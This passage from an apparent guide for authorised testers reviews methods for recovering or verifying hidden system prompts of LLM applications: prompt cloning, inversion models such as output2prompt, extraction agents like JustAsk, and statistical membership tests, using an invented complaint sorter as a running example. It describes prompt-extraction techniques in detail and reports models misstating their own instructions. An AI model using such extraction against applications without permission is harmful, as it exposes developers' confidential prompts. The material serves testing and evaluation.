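The clone therefore consists largely of the application's own statements and may contain repetition. Suppose three similar sentences have 10, 20 and 15 words, in that order. The procedure keeps the 20-word sentence in the first two rounds. In the third, it also keeps the 15-word sentence because there is no later sentence to compare it with.

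The researchers chose the longest sentence because it should contain the most information, and they report that this worked slightly better than choosing the shortest. Their figures show the opposite, with median similarities of 0.645 for the longest and 0.651 for the shortest. The difference is so small that the choice probably doesn't matter.

Finally, the researchers revise the clone. A language model compares the clone's outputs with the application's for the same test questions and suggests edits. The researchers keep an edit only if it makes the outputs more similar.

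### A rebuilt prompt for the sorter

The invented sorter treats every input as a complaint, so the tester can't collect useful sentences from it and has to write the first draft from the earlier findings:

> Summarise this customer complaint in about 40 words. Choose one category: Billing, Delivery, Product, Legal or Other. Rate its urgency from 1 to 5, and give 5 if the complaint mentions a lawyer.

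The revision step still works, and it needs few new submissions because the tester already has 300 cards. The tester deletes the made-up names from those 300 complaints, as the sorter's code appears to do, and runs the draft on them with a comparable model and the same output format. Suppose the comparison shows three differences:

- The draft's summaries exceed 40 words in 93 cases and the sorter's in 6. The tester changes "about 40 words" to "at most 40 words".
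- Three complaints mention a regulator. The sorter gave all three a 5, while the draft gives them 2, 3 and 3. The tester confirms the effect with matched pairs and adds regulators to the lawyer rule.
- The draft suggests a refund in 12 summaries and the sorter in none. If the sorter had no rule against this and suggested refunds as often as the draft, the chance of 300 clean cards would be 0.96³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 200,000. The tester adds "Do not suggest refunds".

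The revised text works much like the real prompt, but the tester can't know that yet. The tester made the three edits to fit the 300 complaints, so only new complaints can provide a fair test. The last edit is also narrower than the real rule, which forbids suggesting any compensation, including vouchers.

### Closed, semi-open and open questions

How much a comparison reveals depends on the questions asked. Qian and colleagues sort questions into three kinds. A closed question has one correct answer, a semi-open question sets a definite task but allows many ways of answering, and an open question leaves almost everything to the model. They tried three questions of each kind and measured how similar the outputs were to the original application's. A score of 1 means the measure detects no difference in meaning.

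| Kind | Example | Similarity with no prompt | Similarity with the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Name the capital of France | 0.89–0.90 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Semi-open | Explain why the sky is blue | 0.77 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Open | Write a poem about love | 0.61–0.97 (best match) | 0.80–0.88 (best match) |

The clone consistently beat a model with no prompt only on semi-open questions. On closed questions it did no better, because nearly any model gives the same fact in much the same way. On open questions the scores were erratic, and the model with no prompt beat the clone on two of the three. Even the original application's repeated answers to the same open question differed considerably, with best matches between 0.73 and 0.97.

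Three questions of each kind is a very small sample, but the result for closed questions agrees with the finding by Chen and colleagues that system prompts hardly affect answers to exam questions. For the sorter, the equivalent of a semi-open question is a complaint that reasonable people might categorise or rate differently, such as one about a parcel that arrived late and damaged.

### The results on 282 questions

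For their main test, Qian and colleagues asked 282 semi-open questions and drew three outputs per question from the original application, the clone, the revised clone and a model with no system prompt. For each question, they took the median and highest similarity between the original's outputs and those of each other system, then averaged these over all the questions.

| | No prompt | Clone | Revised clone |
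|---|---|---|---|
| Median similarity | 0.683 | 0.743 | 0.762 |
| Best match | 0.756 | 0.818 | 0.849 |

The headline claim that clones reach "up to 85% semantic similarity" comes from the bottom row, which averages the best matches. A model with no prompt reaches 76% by the same measure. The median is a fairer summary because the best of several comparisons is usually higher than a typical one. The researchers also describe the improvement in the median as about 8% in relative terms, but it is 7.9 percentage points, or about 11.6% of the starting value.

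The choice of questions favours the method because the researchers kept only those for which the application's outputs differed clearly from those of a model with no prompt. This makes sense for studying what prompts do, but it lowers the no-prompt score and leaves the clone more room to improve. The researchers had generated 510 test questions, three for each of the 170 prompts, so if the 282 came from that set, the selection removed nearly half. The average gain would probably be smaller on all 510. They also appear to have used the same questions to revise the clones and to score them, so part of the last gain, from 0.743 to 0.762, may come from fitting those questions.

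A second difficulty is the scale. The researchers score the original application as 1 against itself, although it gives different outputs each time. If c is the real similarity between its repeated outputs, the share of the possible improvement that the revised clone achieved is

(0.762 − 0.683) / (c − 0.683).

This is 25% if c = 1, 47% if c = 0.85, and about two-thirds if c = 0.80. The same result could therefore come from a mediocre clone or a rather good one, and a few repeated outputs from the original are enough to tell which.

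The reported spread of the gains is also hard to reconcile with the averages. After revision, around 70% of questions gained at least 0.10, and over 35% gained more than 0.20. Those questions alone would raise the average by at least 0.105, yet it rose by only 0.079 for the median and 0.094 for the best match. The remaining 30% would have to lose about 0.04 to 0.09 on average, but the researchers describe losses as rare. I would trust the averages more than the shares, since the argument depends on them less.

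The similarity measure can miss what a tester cares about most. Suppose the original sorter and a clone produce the same summary and category for a complaint, but one rates the urgency 5 and the other 2. The two cards differ by a single character, so they would score very high on similarity of meaning, even though the clone has broken the rule about lawyers. A summary with "and might accept a voucher" added at the end would also score well. For a tool like the sorter, comparing each field separately is more informative than using one similarity score.

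In a last experiment, the researchers ran the clones and the original prompts, which were written for GPT-4o, on a different model, Qwen-Plus. They compared the outputs with those of GPT-4o under the original prompts. The clones scored a median of 0.637, the original prompts 0.622 and no prompt 0.593. The researchers conclude that the clones capture the intended behaviour better than the originals. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o generated the sentences in the clones, so they push Qwen-Plus towards GPT-4o's phrasing. The difference of 0.015 is also so small that it could be due to chance.

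### output2prompt

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) presents output2prompt, the best-known inversion model that works from text alone. It is built from T5, a small language model with 222 million parameters. An earlier method needed the target model's *logits*, the scores it gives to every possible next token, and most commercial services don't reveal these.

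The researchers trained one version on 30,000 user-style prompts, with 64 outputs for each. Processing 64 outputs together would normally take a lot of memory, because the model compares every token with every other. They avoided most of this memory use by having the model process each output separately and combine the results only when it generates the prompt. Training took four hours on one GPU.

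They needed a different training set for system prompts because no large public collection existed. They gave GPT-3.5 the names and descriptions of about 26,000 real custom GPTs and had it write a system prompt of around 200 tokens for each. They then used four requests to each simulated application to produce the 64 outputs. The requests asked for short lists of the application's characteristics, questions a user could ask it, situations where it would be useful, and differences from ChatGPT.

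The results depend heavily on where the test prompts came from:

| Test prompts | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Judged likely to produce similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, like the training set | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99.0% |
| Public role-playing prompts | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77.2% |
| Real custom GPTs | 89.9 | 6.4 | 65.5% |

Cosine similarity measures closeness of meaning, and BLEU measures shared sequences of words. The judge in the last column was a language model that saw only the two prompts, so it predicted whether they would produce similar behaviour without running them. The synthetic prompts all came from one model following one instruction, and an inversion model can learn their shared format. The row for real GPTs is a better guide to actual use, though it rests on only 29 prompts. A BLEU score of 6.4 means the wording was almost entirely different.

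The two measures of meaning can move in opposite directions. After additional training on 50 role-playing prompts, cosine similarity on that set rose from 83.9 to 92.0, but the share judged likely to behave similarly fell from 77.2% to 54.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to a noisy judge. They may be right, but a noisy judge would also make the 99.0% figure less reliable.

The length of the recovered prompts also followed the training set. Hidden prompts averaging 433 tokens were recovered at an average of 204, and those averaging 108 were recovered at 173. Cosine similarity stayed above 97 in both cases, so it barely reflected the loss of about half the text in the long prompts. Real prompts for narrow assistants average well over a thousand words, and a 200-token version of one can be little more than a summary.

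Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their model, output2prompt, may not recover examples that a developer put in the prompt, and it misses rules that ordinary inputs don't trigger. They describe a prompt that tells an LLM to act as a historical analyst, but to switch to being a futurist when the user enters a certain keyword. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the instructions for the historical analyst.

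### Later methods

Researchers have since tried to use fewer outputs and less training. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) requires no training. A language model proposes five candidate prompts from five outputs. The method runs each candidate and counts the words its output shares with the real outputs. The language model then describes the remaining differences and rewrites the candidates. After five rounds, the method returns the best candidate. This process is similar to the revision step in prompt cloning.

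Their early attempts show why one output isn't enough. Given a single reply about start-up ideas, the model produced a prompt that mentioned customer service and cybersecurity, which were details of the reply. With five replies, it could separate what they had in common from what varied. Likewise, rebuilding the sorter's prompt from Dana Whitfield's card alone could produce a prompt about washing machines.

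Li and Klabjan report higher cosine similarity than output2prompt on all their test sets. The lowest scores were for detailed prompts that restrict the output, for instance by forbidding explanations. Testers of narrow tools can therefore expect lower scores, because those tools' prompts are mostly restrictions. The same recovered prompts scored 90.1% with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 71.2% with another, so cosine similarity figures are comparable only within one study.

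Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, argue that a model that turns prompts into outputs already contains much of what is needed to recover prompts from outputs. They therefore reuse the target model unchanged and train only a small component in front of it, which converts the outputs into a form from which the target model can generate the prompt. With eight outputs per system prompt, a language model judged 94.2% of the results similar to the originals, compared with 79.2% for output2prompt in the same test. Only two of the 500 results (0.4%) matched exactly. The test prompts were again synthetic, of the kind used to train output2prompt. The method also requires the target model's weights, the numbers that define it, so applications built on closed models such as GPT or Claude can only be attacked by using an open model as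 a stand-in.

The most recent of these methods trains an inverse model from scratch on text from the target model. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. The target model continues each token into a passage of up to 256 tokens. *PTP* then reverses the order of the tokens in every passage and trains the inverse model on the result, so the model learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given a reply, the inverse model can continue backwards into the prompt that probably came before it.

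One pass through the vocabulary takes about 38 million tokens and an hour on one powerful processor. The researchers then adjust the model with 400 real user prompts. After that, the model needs only one reply per prompt and can generate several candidate prompts for the same reply.

They report an exact-match score of 64.8% on 100 test prompts, compared with 25.4% for the best version of output2prompt. This score is hard to interpret. A prompt recovered word for word has 100% token overlap, so the average overlap should be at least as high as the exact-match rate, but they report 63.6%. At least one of the two measures must differ from its usual definition. On cosine similarity, output2prompt scored slightly higher, at 89.4 compared with 86.1.

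Suhail and colleagues tested user prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, such as a request for help with an advertising campaign, but no long system prompts. A reply usually repeats much of a short request but less of a long system prompt. Exact recovery also depends on how the target model divides text into tokens. When the researchers applied the Qwen-trained inverse model to replies from a Llama model, the exact-match score fell to 17%, although cosine similarity stayed at 84.

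The same study gives a reason not to judge a rebuilt prompt by its text alone. Li and Klabjan's method produced prompts much less similar to the originals than the inverse model's were (65.3 compared with 86.1), but the outputs from those prompts were about as similar to the original outputs (88.8 compared with 88.1). The 88.8 is uncertain by about 9 points either way.

There may be a limit to what any of these methods can recover from text. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) searches for the exact input that reproduces a given output. It uses logits because it finds that text alone may not contain enough information to identify that input. The problem becomes much easier with access to a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses them to recover the exact prompt token by token from the start, trying candidates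 at each position until one produces the observed state. Someone testing a finished application has neither logits nor hidden states.

### What each method costs

| Method | What the tester needs from the application | Other work | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cloning (Qian and colleagues) | Answers to several questions per element, then to test questions | No training, but repeated comparisons | A prompt with similar behaviour |
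| Reverse prompt engineering (Li and Klabjan) | 5 outputs | No training, and about 230 model queries per prompt | The general meaning, with difficulty where the prompt restricts outputs |
| output2prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | 64 short outputs, from 4 requests | 25,000 training prompts with their outputs | A version of about 200 tokens |
| Reusing the target model (Ye and colleagues) | 8 outputs | 15,000 training prompts, the model's weights and 3 hours on 8 processors | The general meaning, almost never the exact text |
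| Previous-token prediction (Suhail and colleagues) | 1 output | About 38 million tokens per training pass, plus 400 prompts | Short user prompts, sometimes nearly word for word |

Li and Klabjan say training output2prompt takes 1.92 million queries. That figure is for the user-prompt version, which uses 64 outputs for each of 30,000 prompts. For the system-prompt version, each request produced 16 outputs, so training took about 100,000 requests. All of these queries go to a model the researcher controls, so the owner of the application being tested never sees them.

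An inversion model therefore takes a lot of work to prepare but little to use, which suits someone who wants to recover hundreds of prompts from similar applications. An authorised tester usually examines only one application. For that, cloning or revising a draft by hand takes less work and is easier to explain to the owner. Every line of the sorter's rebuilt prompt is supported by a test, whereas an inversion model generates lines without any explanation.

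The published inversion models would also fail on the sorter without retraining, because its cards are nothing like the outputs in their training data. A tester could write thousands of different sorting prompts, run complaints through them and train a new model on the resulting cards. Nobody seems to have tried this for a tool with such restricted outputs, and it would take a lot of work to recover a prompt of about forty words.

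### Several prompts, retrieval and tools

All these methods assume that an application uses one fixed prompt. To find out how common this is, Qian and colleagues searched GitHub for LLM projects created since 2024 with more than five stars, a sign of some interest from other users, and found about 4,600. An automatic search for long text stored under names such as "prompt" found system prompts in 1,023 of these, and 1,014 remained after the researchers removed projects with prompts in other languages. Of those, 334 (32.9%) had a single prompt.

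The researchers consider this a low estimate because some projects with many prompts are collections or test sets, not applications. That's fair, but the estimate could also be too high. A project may store one long prompt and build others from short fragments that the search would miss, and a single prompt may still work alongside retrieval or tools. Small public projects are also an uncertain guide to commercial products. The survey shows that single-prompt applications are common, but even on a generous reading they may well be a minority.

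When an application has several prompts, the tester's approach depends on whether they can see which one is active. If users choose a mode, such as "summarise" or "translate", the tester can rebuild each prompt separately. If the application chooses without showing it, the tester first has to sort the outputs by apparent behaviour. Qian and colleagues suggest grouping similar outputs, but leave recovering the selection rule to future work. An inversion model has no obvious way to handle mixed outputs. It generates one prompt per set of outputs, so a mixture would probably produce a blend that matches none of the original prompts.

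Retrieval causes a different mistake. Suppose a delivery assistant looks up the retailer's current policy and answers that parcels to the islands take five days. Cloning would treat this as one more sentence from the application, and its specific details might well make it the longest in its group. The clone would then include the five-day figure as if the developer had written it into the prompt, and would keep repeating it after the policy changed. A tester can reduce this risk by asking about the same subject on different dates and leaving out facts that change.

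Qian and colleagues acknowledge that cloning fails when several models work in sequence and the user sees only the final result, and that no prompt can replace a search engine or a program that runs code. If the retailer connected the sorter to its order system and gave a 5 to any complaint about a parcel more than ten days late, a tester might work out the rule correctly. The rebuilt prompt would still get many complaints wrong, because it couldn't look up the order and customers often don't mention when they placed it.

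## Checking whether an inferred prompt is right

The rebuilt prompt for the invented sorter still needs checking against evidence that wasn't used to write it. If you ask the application for its instructions, which is the obvious check, the answer is often less reliable than it looks.

### Why a self-report is weak evidence

A model answers a question about its instructions as it answers any other, by generating likely text. That text may be a copy of its system prompt, but a model with no system prompt can still produce a plausible set of instructions. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, point out that LLMs can write prompts about as well as people do. A fluent, well-organised answer is therefore no sign that the text is genuine.

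The model may invent an instruction. It may paraphrase a real one and change its scope, for instance by turning "a lawyer or regulator" into "legal threats". Or it may describe a trained habit as a written rule. This last error is the hardest to catch, because the description is true of the model's behaviour. For example, a model trained to refuse help with crimes may list a ban on illegal activity among its instructions. A tester who tries a few illegal requests will see refusals and take them as confirmation, even if the prompt has no such line.

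Leading questions make this worse. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison describes a user who asked xAI's Grok 4 Heavy for its prompt and was told that it couldn't show it. The user asked whether this was because the prompt forbade it, and the chatbot said yes. Willison at first took the refusal as a protective measure that the ordinary Grok 4 lacked, then added two corrections. Another user's screenshot suggested that the page was failing to display tags in the prompt, so the apparent refusal could have been a display fault. And when Grok 4 Heavy did produce prompt text, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt by searching the web. The "yes" doesn't help decide between these explanations, because a model can easily agree with a suggestion whatever its prompt contains.

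A detailed self-report can be stronger evidence. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the published prompt for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. When he asked the model about the tool, it described when it would use it and said the rules came from text that the application adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are on. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remain unpublished. He is probably right, but the previous model's published prompt described the same tool, and the new model may have seen text about it in training. However, the old prompt called for a single warning, whereas the model described several attempts to redirect the conversation before the warning. A user could check part of the account by asking the model to end a chat,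 which it said it would do after a confirmation.

A line in a self-report is stronger evidence of an instruction if the model would rarely produce that line without it. Suppose models mention being helpful and honest in 95% of self-reports when the prompt contains that instruction, and in 90% when it doesn't. Seeing the line then multiplies the odds that the instruction exists by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose a model would mention a 40-word limit in 50% of self-reports if the prompt had one, and in 0.5% if it didn't. Seeing that limit multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.005, or 100.

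### An early estimate of whether an extraction is genuine

By 2023, people were posting what they said were the hidden prompts of products such as Bing Chat, and outsiders had no way to check them. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito reasoned that if several attempts to extract the same prompt give consistent text, the text is less likely to be made up. They tested how reliable this agreement is on 11 models, using prompts they already knew from three collections.

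For each hidden prompt, the researchers sent up to 105 queries, resetting the service between queries, and kept every answer as a candidate. They then trained a small model on 16,000 candidates from a separate set of known prompts. Given one candidate and the others for the same prompt, the model estimated what share of the real prompt's tokens that candidate contained. The researchers averaged this estimate over different orderings of the other candidates. They chose the candidate with the highest average as their guess and treated that average as the probability that the guess was right.

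A guess counted as approximately right if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By that measure, the average success rate ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for Llama-2-chat-70B. When the estimate was above 90%, the guess was right more than 90% of the time on every model charted except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was about 80%.

Most of the guesses were right anyway, which makes this detector look better than it is. Someone who trusted every guess from Llama-2-chat-70B without looking at the estimate would also have been right about 95% of the time. Alpaca-7B is a better test of the estimate, which raised the share of correct guesses there from about 68% to 80%. The measure of success also ignores additions. A guess that contained the whole prompt followed by three invented rules would still count as right, and a tester might then report those rules to a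 developer as real.

The prompts were also much shorter than those of real products, and one collection excluded anything over 256 tokens. When Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested commercial chatbots, they acknowledged that they generally could not verify an extraction, because the companies kept most system prompts private. Their only reference was a public version of Claude 3's prompt.

### JustAsk and the 41 models

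In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agreement between answers in a similar way on newer models and reported success on all 41 they tried. Their tool, JustAsk, is a coding agent that converses with a target model, tries different approaches and favours those that have worked. It had up to 20 attempts per model.

The main weakness is the definition of success. The researchers averaged two measures, the similarity in meaning between answers to the same approach and the similarity between answers to different approaches, and counted an average of 0.7 or more as success. Every model passed, the lowest with 0.715. The success rate would have been 90.2% at a threshold of 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% at 0.85.

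A threshold that everything passes can't separate good extractions from bad ones. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the score with two answers that score 0.891. Both describe an assistant as helpful, harmless and honest and mention that it declines harmful requests. Almost any modern assistant could produce both answers without a system prompt. The researchers don't report comparing self-descriptions from two unrelated models, which would have been a useful control. If those also scored 0.8, a high score would mean only that assistants describe themselves in similar terms.

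Their own grading of the results is much more modest than the headline claim. Of the extractions from 41 models, they classed 2% (about 1) as verbatim, 29% (about 12) as detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% (about 28) as weak descriptions with a basic identity and generic guidelines. The verbatim extraction came from Grok, which discloses its instructions freely.

Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer. StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the approach, yet it scored 0.770 and counted as a success. The researchers attribute such errors, probably correctly, to training data that contained other models' outputs. But the same training data can also lead a model to misreport its instructions.

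Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. According to the caption of the full results table, the researchers recorded similarity within one approach for 2 models and between approaches for 32, but the table gives both figures for all 41. MiniMax M2.1 has both figures even though the log shows only one attempt, and calculating a similarity requires at least two answers. The researchers also report that 91% of the extracted prompts contain explicit priority statements, but the table marks a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models. These discrepancies may be editing errors, but they make it unclear which scores were measured.

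### Checks against known text

Zheng and colleagues also compared some extractions with real prompts, which is much better evidence. Their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI publishes. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the extraction had a similarity of 0.94 to text that a third party had recovered from the installed program. Extractions from two coding tools with public source code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, scored 0.872 and 0.671 against that code.

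Grok's score of 0.89 is almost the same as the score of the two generic answers in the worked example, so it proves little by itself. The details are more convincing, because the extraction included a particular tag and the name of a paid subscription, which a model would be unlikely to invent. Still, Grok was the most open model in the study, so a good match there doesn't show that extractions from more guarded models are accurate.

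The researchers also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but they don't give the number of observations. A high correlation doesn't mean that the two scores are close. If three extractions had consistency scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracy scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation would be 1, but a tester who relied on consistency would overestimate the accuracy of all three.

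The controlled experiment on four models, where accuracy averaged 0.719 for unprotected prompts, has another problem. The researchers built its "known" prompts from what the models had said about themselves in the first part of the study. These prompts asked for helpfulness, safety and honesty and listed the usual refusals, so a model that ignored its prompt and described its trained habits could still score well. Asking the same questions without the prompt would have shown how much of the 0.719 came from those habits, but the researchers don't report doing so.

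A separate comparison used a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and got scores between 0.727 and 0.812 on four models. Each score is the best of three attempts, chosen by comparing them with the true prompt. An outside tester doesn't have the true prompt, so they can't choose the best attempt this way and should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the central problem in their limitations. They write that where no public prompt exists, the score measures "agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". Most of the 41 models have no public prompt.

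### Whether the models had a hidden prompt at all

The researchers reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, rather than through finished applications. A developer who calls a model through a plain API normally writes the system prompt, so if the developer doesn't send one, the model may not have one. The list included 23 models with publicly available weights and 6 versions that members of the public had trained further. A company that hosts such a model has no obvious need to add instructions.

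If there was no hidden prompt, JustAsk recovered a description of the model's training. In one log that fits this reading quite well, Claude Opus 4.5 shared some principles but denied having a document to quote and questioned how reliably it could report on itself. The researchers counted a later conversation with the model as a success. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to its Claude apps' prompts do not apply to the API, so an answer through the API is not evidence about the apps' prompts.

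Some APIs, however, do add hidden text to requests. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, records that xAI's public collection included prompts the company inserts before API requests to Grok models. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found a sign of the same practice at OpenAI. He asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, without a system prompt of his own, and got the right answer. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the right date in French.

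A model can't learn today's date from training, so if it states the date correctly, something else must have supplied it. A correct date is better evidence of hidden text than a page of self-described principles, though it reveals only one line of that text. *Just Ask* offers no comparable evidence for most of the 41 models, so its headline result shows that the models describe themselves fairly consistently, not that 41 hidden prompts exist.

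### Which checks deserve most trust

The table lists the available checks roughly from strongest to weakest for somebody who wants to know the content of a prompt.

| Check | What it can establish | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Developer confirmation | The wording, and the dates when it was active | The developer may consult an old version or overlook text that a provider adds |
| Published prompt | The wording that the developer chose to publish | Missing sections, other versions, or an old date |
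| Code on the user's device | The wording that the program can send | Unused features, or instructions added on the server |
| Prediction of new outputs | Behaviour on inputs like those tested | Different prompts may predict the same outputs |
| Agreement between methods | That a finding doesn't depend on one method | The methods may share a source of error |
| Repetition | That the answer is stable | Inventions, habits and stored answers can be stable too |

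The ranking of evidence depends on the question. For someone who wants to know how the application behaves, how well the inferred prompt predicts that behavior matters most, because a model may not follow an instruction that the developer has confirmed. Code from yesterday's update may also be better evidence than a prompt published a year ago.

Few companies publish their prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI did so for their leading systems. In late September 2026, xAI's Grok prompts were still public on GitHub but were listed as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects that September. A tester of the current Grok can use the published text as a hypothesis but shouldn't assume that it is still in use. Even a recently updated collection can be incomplete. After Grok produced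 antisemitic posts, xAI blamed a system prompt and quoted from it. Willison pointed out that one of the quoted lines appeared nowhere in the published history.

Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Willison notes that the published prompts cover the consumer apps but not Claude Code or Claude Cowork. They are also dated, and Haiku 4.5, for instance, has one from October 2025 and another from January 2026. A fair comparison therefore needs the right app, the right date and web search turned off.

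Willison also showed how prediction can support a published prompt. Fable 5.1's prompt contains a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude gave almost the same reply, including the axolotl. A model might well decline to draw Sonic without being told to, but it is unlikely to offer a skateboarding axolotl by chance. That detail is therefore better evidence that the text is in use than many replies the model might have given anyway.

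Code on the user's device can serve the same purpose for coding agents. Willison, for example, quoted Codex's base instructions for GPT-5.5 directly from OpenAI's public code. Public code also lets researchers score extractions properly, as Zheng and colleagues did for two coding tools. They also report accuracy figures for three closed products, but don't explain what they used as the true prompts, so those figures are much harder to interpret.

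Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. If an application's self-report lists legal complaints as urgent, and matched pairs show that mentioning a lawyer raises the score, the two findings support each other. Two self-reports from differently worded questions add much less, because the same trained habit can produce both, and ten repeats of one question add even less.

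### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

A tester who has a complete prompt can use a *prompt membership test* to check statistically whether an application is running it. The retailer might test its own sorter this way after a contractor has maintained it for a year, or test a competitor's tool that looks like a copy.

The tester sends the same inputs to the application and to the same model running the known prompt, and collects several outputs from each. A permutation test then estimates how often randomly shuffling the outputs between the two groups would produce a difference in meaning at least as large as the one observed. If this is rare, the application is probably running something else. Otherwise, the outputs are compatible with the known prompt, but they don't prove that the application uses it.

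The number of outputs limits how small the test's p-value can be. With three outputs from each side, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups, and swapping the groups doesn't change the gap. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, even if the prompts have nothing in common. A fourth output from each side lowers the minimum to 2/70, or about 3%. Using a second input, with three outputs per side, lowers it further, to (2/20)² or 1%, if the tester shuffles each input's outputs separately and adds the gaps.

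The test can go wrong by rejecting the known prompt when the application is running it, or by accepting it when the application is running another. The tester sets the first error rate by choosing a threshold for the p-value. The second error rate depends on how differently the application behaves under the two prompts.

For the invented sorter, the urgency score allows a simpler test with error rates that are easy to calculate. The tester submits five complaints that mention a lawyer for an obviously harmless reason. With the known prompt, each should get a 5 about 95% of the time, and without the lawyer rule about 10% of the time. The tester accepts the known prompt if at least four of the five get a 5. The error rates are then:

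- Rejecting the known prompt when it is in use: 1 − (0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05) ≈ 2.3%
- Accepting it when the tool has no lawyer rule: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05%

These rates apply only to a rival prompt without the rule. If a competitor had rewritten every sentence but kept the rule about lawyers, the test would accept the known prompt about 97.7% of the time. The test detects shared behaviour, so a retailer who wanted to prove copying would need something more distinctive, such as an arbitrary detail like the axolotl.

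The reference also has to run on the right model, or the outputs may differ even though the prompts are identical. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used this difference to identify the model behind a service. They set up 60 services by running ten prompts on each of six models, and drew 20 outputs from every service. They then ran their guess of the prompt on all six models and chose the model whose outputs shared the most text with the service's. This identified the right model for 71.7% of the services, compared with about 17% by random choice. At that rate, a tester who relied on the method would compare against the wrong reference more than a quarter of the time.

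### Fifty new complaints for the sorter

To check the rebuilt prompt, the tester of the invented sorter writes 50 new complaints. Twenty mention a lawyer or a regulator and thirty mention neither. The tester submits each complaint to the sorter twice and also runs it on the comparable model with both the rebuilt prompt and a generic prompt. The generic prompt asks for the same three fields, with the same categories and scale, but has no rules about urgency. The tester makes no edits until all the results are in.

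This table shows how often each urgency score matched the sorter's first card:

| | 30 complaints without a lawyer or regulator | 20 complaints with one | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter, second run | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| Rebuilt prompt | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Generic prompt | 28 | 5 | 33 |

The rebuilt prompt's 46 matches out of 50 (92%) should be compared with two other scores. The generic prompt, written without knowledge of the rules, matches 33 times, and the sorter matches itself only 47 times. The rebuilt prompt therefore covers (46 − 33)/(47 − 33) = 13/14, or about 93%, of the distance between those two scores.

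The 47 is a useful yardstick, but a rebuilt prompt could match the sorter more than 47 times without anything being wrong. Suppose the sorter gives a certain complaint a 3 in 80% of runs and a 4 in the other 20%. Two runs of the sorter then agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, while a rebuilt prompt that always gives a 3 would match the sorter 80% of the time.

The rebuilt prompt's advantage over the generic prompt is unlikely to be luck. On 15 complaints, only one of the two prompts matches, and it is the rebuilt prompt on 14 of them. The sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (1 + 15)/2¹⁵, or about 0.001. The 92% match rate is less certain, since with 50 complaints the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 97%. This test found no clear difference between the rebuilt prompt and the original, but that doesn't show that the rebuilt prompt is as good.

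All of the advantage comes from the 20 complaints that mention a lawyer or regulator. If such complaints make up 2% of the retailer's real mail, the match rates in ordinary use would be

rebuilt: 0.98 × 27/30 + 0.02 × 19/20 ≈ 90%

generic: 0.98 × 28/30 + 0.02 × 5/20 ≈ 92%.

If a tester had drawn 50 complaints at random from the mail, probably at most one would have triggered the rule, and the tester might have concluded that the rebuilt prompt was useless. The overall match rate depends heavily on which complaints are chosen, so a report should give the separate columns as well as the total.

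If the rebuilt prompt misses on the same three ordinary complaints that the sorter scores differently from one run to the next, those are close calls and there is nothing to correct. The one miss among the other 20 is more informative. That complaint mentions an ombudsman, an official who settles disputes between customers and companies. The sorter gives it a 5 both times, and the rebuilt prompt gives it a 3. The sorter's model may count an ombudsman as a regulator while the comparable model doesn't, or the hidden rule may be broader than the rebuilt one. If the tester adds ombudsmen to the prompt, the new version needs to be tested on fresh complaints.

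### The part of the compensation rule that stays hidden

The rebuilt prompt forbids suggesting refunds, while the hidden one forbids suggesting any compensation. The tester reads the sorter's and the rebuilt prompt's summaries of the 50 new complaints and finds no suggestion of vouchers, discounts or free gifts in either set.

On these complaints, the wider ban doesn't change the output, because the model wouldn't have suggested any of these things anyway. The tester therefore has no reason to add the rule. The match on urgency can't help the tester find it either, because the rebuilt prompt would still match 46 of the 50 scores if the retailer deleted the ban on compensation from the sorter.

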